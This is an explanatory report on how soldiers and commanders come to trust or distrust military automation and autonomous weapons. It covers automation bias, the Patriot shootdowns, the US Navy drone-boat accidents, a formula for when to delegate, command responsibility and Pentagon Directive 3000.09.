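An operator who is paying attention can still accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement. This bias causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine despite evidence that it is wrong. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which participants with very good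 but imperfect automation made both kinds of error.

Horowitz and colleagues also use the Patriot shootdowns as an example, noting that people kept the final authority to fire in both cases. The example fits the Tornado well, because the crew believed the symbol and launched, but it fits the F/A-18 less well. By Hawley's account, the tactical director misunderstood what his order would make the system do and did not decide to fire. He needed a clear display of which mode the batteries were in, and a warning to be more sceptical of the screen would not have prevented the misunderstanding.

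Automation bias isn't inevitable. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the chance of a real attack was about even, and correctly reported a malfunction.

People can also trust machines too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite research in which people preferred a human forecaster even after seeing an algorithm do better, and lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. In one survey, troops who direct air strikes tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, partly because they thought a pilot at risk would try harder. Other military personnel dispute that finding and say troops are learning to trust drones.

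Knowledge of AI may help explain why some people rely on it too little and others too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

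Such a pattern would be a problem for military training, because a short course might overcome soldiers' reluctance but leave them confident enough to trust the machine too much. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show how a course would affect a particular soldier.

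### The Navy's drone boat accidents

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats that summer. In one, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Its captain was thrown into the water, but was rescued and declined medical attention.

Some weeks later, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic.

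Reuters' source blamed both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats.

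That explanation is much vaguer than the British board's account of the Tornado, and gives a commander little to act on. The moving boat might have failed to detect the stalled one, in which case an operator should keep these boats well away from obstacles. Or its software might have detected the danger and sent a command that never reached the engine. The operator should then distrust that combination of boat and software, but might reasonably keep using the same software on another boat.

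The towing accident may damage trust more than the collision, because sailors work close to these boats when they launch, refuel and recover them. They need to know that a boat under tow won't start driving itself. They have the same reason for caution as the soldiers who wouldn't use an armed robot that moved unexpectedly.

### What repairs trust

The inquiries into these failures did not measure trust before and after, so they provide only indirect evidence about how to repair trust. They are more useful for deciding when people should trust a system again.

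Disclosure is a start, because people can't adjust to a fault they haven't been told about. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. General Atomics explained its drone wingman's April 2026 crash much faster, but its job was easier because nobody had died and the fault was in its own software. On the Gettysburg, the most valuable disclosure would have been telling the watch before the accident that the identification system was down.

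Disclosing faults can also reduce trust, and sometimes it should. The Navy discovered that the Gettysburg's identification problem affected other ships, so the captains of those ships had good reason to trust their systems less until the Navy fixed them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

Finding a cause helps commanders restrict only what is unsafe, provided they don't stop at the first cause they find. If the Tornado's transponder had been the only cause, the Air Force could have repaired transponders and carried on. But the British board also listed crew training and the battery's isolation, which would have remained dangerous even if every transponder had worked.

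Test results are better evidence that a failure has been fixed than an announcement is. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software written partly to prevent more shootdowns of friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that simulated friendly shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common in the test. The crews were also not trained well enough, which made it hard to judge the software. Yet these problems were mostly ignored in the request to field the software.

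Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. If Patriot shoots down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, testers would need about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, which is more than any test programme will fly. Testers can instead recreate the circumstances of the failure, such as an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a battery that has lost contact with headquarters, and see whether the crew and the software now respond correctly. They should also vary those circumstances, because otherwise the tests may only show that the crew has learned to handle one specific scenario.

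Restricting a system can keep people safe while engineers work on it, but operators have to understand the restriction. They did not understand the standby order issued after the Tornado was shot down. A better order would have taken the batteries out of automatic mode, so that readying a launcher could not cause it to fire.

Restrictions can also last a long time. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. The Army had added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became expert at the job. Similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script. On that evidence, the Air Force had good reason to keep the restriction, and the Army could have strengthened its case for lifting it by keeping experienced crews in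 their posts.

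## How commanders weigh consequences and responsibility

A commander may share an operator's confidence that a drone can find its own way through a jammed valley, yet still refuse to let it try. The operator is mainly judging how likely the drone is to succeed, while the commander must also consider what happens if it fails, what else the unit could do, and who will answer for the result.

### The delegation threshold

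Let *p* be the probability that the drone succeeds by itself. Success is worth *B*, failure costs *C*, and the best alternative, such as keeping a pilot in control or cancelling the mission, is worth *A*, all on the same scale. On average, delegating the job is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. That beats the alternative when:

*p* > (*A* + *C*) / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose a drone's success is worth 10 points, its failure loses 90, and having a pilot steer by hand is worth 5. The drone must then succeed more than 95% of the time to be the better choice. A drone that succeeds 93% of the time averages only 3 points, because each failure cancels the value of nine successes.

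| Situation | *B* | *C* | *A* | Success probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot could do the job fairly well | 10 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| Failure could kill civilians | 10 | 990 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Jamming rules out a pilot, and the unit needs the drone | 10 | 90 | −40 | 50% |
| Jamming rules out a pilot, and failure could kill civilians | 10 | 990 | −40 | 95% |

In the third row, *A* is negative because something bad will probably happen if nobody scouts ahead, such as a patrol walking into an ambush. Jamming has made the alternative much worse without improving the drone. The last row shows that even when the alternative is bad, the threshold stays at 95% if the consequences of failure are severe enough.

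The reliability threshold also determines how much evidence a commander needs. Five trials without a failure are enough to claim at least 50% reliability with 95% confidence, but claiming at least 99.5% would take 598 such trials.

The drone's quality stops mattering at the extremes. No drone is worth the risk if the alternative to using it is as good as success, and any chance of success is worth taking if the alternative is as bad as failure.

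### Why an operator and a commander can disagree

Suppose a drone succeeds on 97% of its missions. An operator who has flown it ten times has a 74% chance of never having seen it fail. A commander who authorises 200 missions has a 99.8% chance of having to explain at least one failure. This helps explain why a commander may expect the drone to fail eventually even when its operator thinks it works, though it doesn't change whether any particular mission is worthwhile.

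The commander may also face personal consequences that the mission's value doesn't include. In the first row of the table, a drone with a 97% chance of success is worth 7 on average, against 5 for the pilot, so the army should want the commander to use it. But suppose a machine's failure would bring an inquiry that adds 200 to the commander's loss, while nobody investigates a mediocre mission with a pilot in control. This raises the commander's *C* to 290 and the threshold to 98.3%. The drone is now worth only 1 on average to the commander, who sensibly chooses the pilot even though the drone is better for the army.

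Pressure from superiors can also push commanders toward using drones. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the US military. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January and have the headquarters ready for initial operations by October 2027. An officer in the new command may come to see an idle drone as a failure. That would correct some of the bias against drones, but it could also lead officers to use drones that aren't good enough.

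### Peacetime, limited war and Ukraine

In peacetime, commanders usually have a good alternative to handing control to an autonomous vehicle. A unit on exercise can steer by hand or try again tomorrow, and no enemy will exploit the delay. An accident could kill a soldier for no military gain. Commanders should therefore set a high threshold for delegating anything dangerous, although little is lost if an unarmed drone crashes on an empty range.

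A country fighting a limited war has more to gain, but often has decent alternatives. It may have other aircraft available, and hitting the wrong building could widen the war or alienate an ally. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis presumably had existing software that worked well enough. If so, *A* was fairly high, and the new software had to be very likely to work to be worth installing during combat.

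Armed forces in this position often use less autonomy than their weapons have. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the radio link. Just Security notes that operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive.

Ukraine's alternatives are often much worse. In June 2025 it used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Software on each drone could adjust the flight path after the signal failed, pick out and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. A drone that depended entirely on its link could easily have been useless that far from home. Success was also very valuable, and a military airfield has fewer civilians than a town. Every factor in the formula favoured delegating the last part of the flight, but operators still chose the final targets on their screens.

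Russia may have gone further. According to Ukrainian intelligence, in February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The threshold for delegating depends on values as well as circumstances. A force that cares little about killing civilians will assign *C* a lower value and delegate sooner, even if its software is no better.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government is more likely to accept risky automation in its nuclear forces if it fears losing the ability to retaliate after an attack. Suppose it values an accidental nuclear war at −1,000,000 and success at 10. If the alternative to automation is tolerable, no software could be reliable enough to justify the risk. But if the government values the alternative at −900,000 because it expects a disarming attack, the required reliability drops to about 10%. This is true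 even if the government has misread its enemy.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the commander's best estimate of *p* but doesn't account for how reliable that estimate is. Suppose one drone has a well-established success rate of 95%, while another is equally likely to have a rate of 99% or 91%. Each has a 95% chance of succeeding on a single mission. Over 100 missions, the first drone should fail about five times, while the second should fail either about once or about nine times. The second drone may still be worth trying first on easy missions because the commander can learn which rate it has, a benefit the formula leaves out.

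Real missions also have more than two outcomes. If a drone fails on five missions in 100 but turns back safely on four of those five, counting all five as crashes will make it look far worse than it is. A commander would do better to estimate the probability and loss for each kind of failure separately.

An enemy who adapts can also lower *p*, perhaps just as the unit has come to depend on the software.

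The formula's most important omission is the law of war, which limits what a commander may do whatever the average result. An attack that deliberately targets civilians is illegal even if it would shorten the war, so the formula can only help a commander choose between lawful options. It also doesn't specify whose losses count. The unit gains most of the benefit from a successful strike, while people who had no say in the decision may suffer most of the harm from a failed one.

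### Answering for software nobody could predict

In law, command responsibility means that a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Officers also use the phrase more loosely to mean that a commander answers for everything the unit does.

The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a drone can't commit a crime. If a drone attacks a bus, there may be no guilty subordinate, so prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. They might succeed if the commander knew the drone couldn't tell buses from trucks and sent it anyway. It would be much harder if the drone had passed its tests and then did something nobody expected.

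A military service can remove an officer because it has lost confidence in them, without proving a crime. So an attack might end a commander's career even if a court finds nobody guilty of it.

Just Security gives an example of how hard it can be to assign responsibility. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones search for them one by one and carry out an unlawful attack. The commander had approved a strike on a formation that no longer existed, and it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible for the unlawful attack.

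The commander could have reduced the risk by giving the swarm a smaller search area or telling it to return if the formation broke up. But the commander would have needed to know that the software might go after individual tanks, and to have a way to stop it. Without that knowledge, the commander bears the blame for a choice the software made. Commanders have reason to worry about this, since an Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer whose order to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

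An officer in this position can be sure of controlling only whether the system goes on the mission. Refusing to use it can therefore be a way to regain some control, even if the officer thinks it will probably work.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last reissued in January 2023. The directive says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

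How much human judgement is appropriate depends on the situation. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile over open sea, so they might exercise judgement by deciding when to switch the defences to automatic. Someone planning a strike in a town has more time and more people to consider. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately flexible. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the wording without clearing up its ambiguity. Flexibility is useful to a commander before a mission, but afterwards investigators may decide that a different amount of judgement was appropriate.

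The directive is more specific about what designers must provide. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further operator input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The services must also provide training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it. A commander who receives a weapon without this training and doctrine has good grounds to complain, and perhaps to refuse it.

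Senior commanders have to use each weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. They can't turn a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected into one that selects its own because jamming has cut the link. Even if the delegation threshold has dropped to 50%, they would need a separate approval, unless the weapon is exempt, as certain defences against incoming attacks are. In an urgent case, senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records.

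These concerns don't justify refusing most of the autonomy that commanders leave unused. The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a scouting drone that plans its own route or lands itself. It also states that minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It calls for an acceptable level of risk while still achieving the mission, so commanders can also consider the harm of doing nothing.

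Some Pentagon leaders nevertheless read the original 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, according to Lawfare. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials determine which weapons need a review. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts found these additions helpful and saw no major new limits in the revision. Explaining the policy should help officers who hesitate because of a rule that doesn't exist, but it won't help those who understand the policy and worry about being blamed.

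The update that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered appears to be overdue. It was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law that would require appropriate human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

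The update may have to cover software used only at headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat targeting software as a weapon system, because it can combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike. Suppose such software gives a commander 50 targets to approve in ten minutes, which leaves 12 seconds for each, and crewed aircraft then bomb the approved targets. No vehicle is autonomous, but the commander depends on software at least as much as one who sends out a drone.

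### Do commanders really distrust these systems?

Some of the best-known evidence of hesitation comes from American troops on the ground who direct air strikes. In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) pointed out that discussion of drones often focused on what they could do. The researchers had surveyed several hundred of these troops, and interviewed some, about whether they preferred support from drones or crewed aircraft. They concluded that the troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy. Part of the objection was that drone pilots were too far away to care, and the researchers reported hearing them described as coffee-drinking gamers.

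Critics replied that the study had misread what happens in practice. In January 2018 an article in War on the Rocks pointed out that none of the interviewees quoted by the researchers mentioned experience with drones. In their own article, the researchers also didn't report how many respondents had ever called in support from a drone. If most respondents had never worked with a drone crew, the survey measured the drones' reputation more than their performance. The critics added that drone pilots are deeply committed to protecting troops and react to the fighting emotionally and physically.

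That April, another article in War on the Rocks discussed the battle for Raqqa in Syria. It cited a unit commander who described endless demand for close air support from Predators and Reapers, although other aircraft were available. The critics took this as evidence that troops preferred drones, and thought the fighting might already have made the survey out of date.

The demand at Raqqa shows that troops relied on drones, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted drones more than crewed aircraft. Suppose 80 of 100 controllers would choose a crewed aircraft if both kinds were overhead, but in 70 of 100 fights only a drone can arrive in time. Drones will provide most of the support even though most controllers would prefer crewed aircraft. The unit commander's remark also came from an Air Force news release, which was unlikely to quote someone dissatisfied with drones. Better evidence would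 be records of which aircraft controllers requested when both kinds were available with suitable weapons.

The troops' doubts may also have been partly correct. CNAS (2018) described the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone's pilot sees sharp video of a small area but lacks the wider view from a cockpit. That can lead to mistakes when friendly and enemy troops are close together. CNAS concluded that the military should build better drones instead of reconsidering its commitment to them.

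Both sides were mostly arguing about remotely piloted aircraft, so the study provides little evidence about trust in autonomy software. A soldier who wants a pilot overhead may object to the remote pilot's absence from danger or to the narrow camera view. We can't infer from either objection whether the same soldier would let a drone navigate by itself.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers about AI at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future senior commanders. His survey experiment, described in 2023, varied whether the military used AI for tactical or strategic decisions and whether a person or a machine oversaw it. Officers tended to view tactical uses with human oversight more favourably. They could also support adopting a technology they didn't trust, perhaps because they expected rivals to adopt it. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have also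 studied the attitudes of US cadets.

In Australia, Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed hundreds of officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The cadets were more willing to deploy alongside robots under close human control than alongside fully autonomous ones. The survey is useful evidence of what future officers think before they have much experience, but cadets haven't had to choose between an autonomous vehicle and a worse alternative.

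Surveys also depend on how well their questions measure what researchers want to know. *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (Chapa, 2025) raises this issue in reviewing research on public attitudes to drones, and it applies to surveys of officers too. Someone who says they wouldn't serve alongside an autonomous robot may think that it will fail, that failure would be terrible, or that a person could do the job better. These reasons correspond to *p*, *C* and *A*, and they call for different responses.

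A more informative survey would fix all three. Researchers could tell half the officers about a drone with a 90% chance of success and the other half about a human patrol with the same chance, then describe identical consequences and alternatives to both groups. If more officers chose to send the patrol than the drone, the difference would show that they were reluctant to use machines for reasons other than expected performance. The survey still wouldn't show what those officers would do in combat.

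Existing studies show that many military people express reservations, especially about machines acting without human oversight, but not how often those reservations keep a good system out of a mission.

### Who should judge what is trustworthy

Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that operators should have the decisive say. Plummer, a former Army officer who now works for an advocacy group, fears that engineers would produce secure, elegant systems that fail in the field, and that lawyers and compliance officers would focus on explanations and on having someone to blame. Operators know whether a system reduces their workload and works when communications are poor, and their lives depend on it. Plummer wants Congress to require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production or use.

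This would probably catch problems that a specification misses, such as a radio that passes in the laboratory but overheats in the field. Plummer would also let units test systems early and deal directly with the companies that make them. But this approach measures trustworthiness by adoption, and soldiers can enthusiastically adopt a bad system. Patriot crews, for example, trusted their software more than they should have. Plummer is right to ask whether a system fails gracefully, but an operator can't learn that from ten flawless missions.

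Engineers and testers can make the system fail on purpose, compare software versions, and look for rare faults that no single unit would notice. But they may test the wrong conditions, or declare a system ready without noticing that its display is useless to someone under fire.

Lawyers and policymakers can speak for people who are neither operators nor engineers, such as a family living beside a target, who have an interest in how the drone works but no say in an operators' assessment. Explanations can also help a commander make a lawful decision beforehand, as well as help assign blame afterwards. But legal standards can be vague, and they differ between allies. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, identifies three different policy formulations on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, so officers in the same headquarters may be working to different rules.

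Different groups can handle different parts of the delegation formula. Testers can best estimate *p*, while operators and commanders know most about *A* and whether people can use the system under pressure. Law and policy can require *C* to include harm to outsiders, and can forbid some missions outright. It makes sense to let operators veto a system they find unusable, but their approval shouldn't be enough to send it into combat.

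The ethicists Heather Roff and David Danks raised a deeper objection to relying on tests in their 2018 article *Trust but Verify*. They argued that a truly autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in war for soldiers to trust it as they trust a rifle. Soldiers would need trust more like their trust in each other, based on understanding the machine's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks thought the way the military bought weapons and trained people gave soldiers no opportunity to develop this trust.

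In practice, a drone's values can mean the priorities it follows when its orders conflict. Suppose a drone has orders to stay hidden and return by dusk, but the only quick route home crosses open ground. Its operator needs to know which order takes priority. Knowing this could help the operator predict what the drone will do somewhere it hasn't been tested. Testers can check that prediction by giving the drone conflicting orders. Roff and Danks's argument is therefore a good reason to test priorities as well as success rates, but it doesn't show that soldiers need to relate to a drone as they would to a comrade.

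Many discussions of autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, including Wyatt, 2026) argues that this assumes fairly simple machines and encourages people to micromanage them. It proposes replacing control with command, starting from how officers already delegate to people. Many Western armed forces teach mission command, in which a leader sets out the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result.

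For a drone, this might mean telling it to find the vehicles threatening a convoy, stay north of a river and turn back if it meets civilians. The commander wouldn't approve every turn, which jamming would make impossible. This suits the way autonomy software works and makes the commander set limits before the link fails.

Mission command among people depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that machines meet some of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant has to answer for ignoring the purpose of an order, but a drone might follow the words and miss the purpose, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The commander would delegate the decision but keep all the responsibility, so the limits set for the drone and its ability to obey them would matter even more.

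The companies that make the software may also claim a say in how it is used. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, clashed over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A developer may know better than anyone where its model is unreliable, which is a strong reason to listen when it advises against a use. But a commander can't plan a mission around software that a company might withdraw halfway through. The White House memorandum in June told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or block military AI that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That would give commanders less reason to worry about losing the software mid-mission, but they would still need to know whether the developer was right about its faults.
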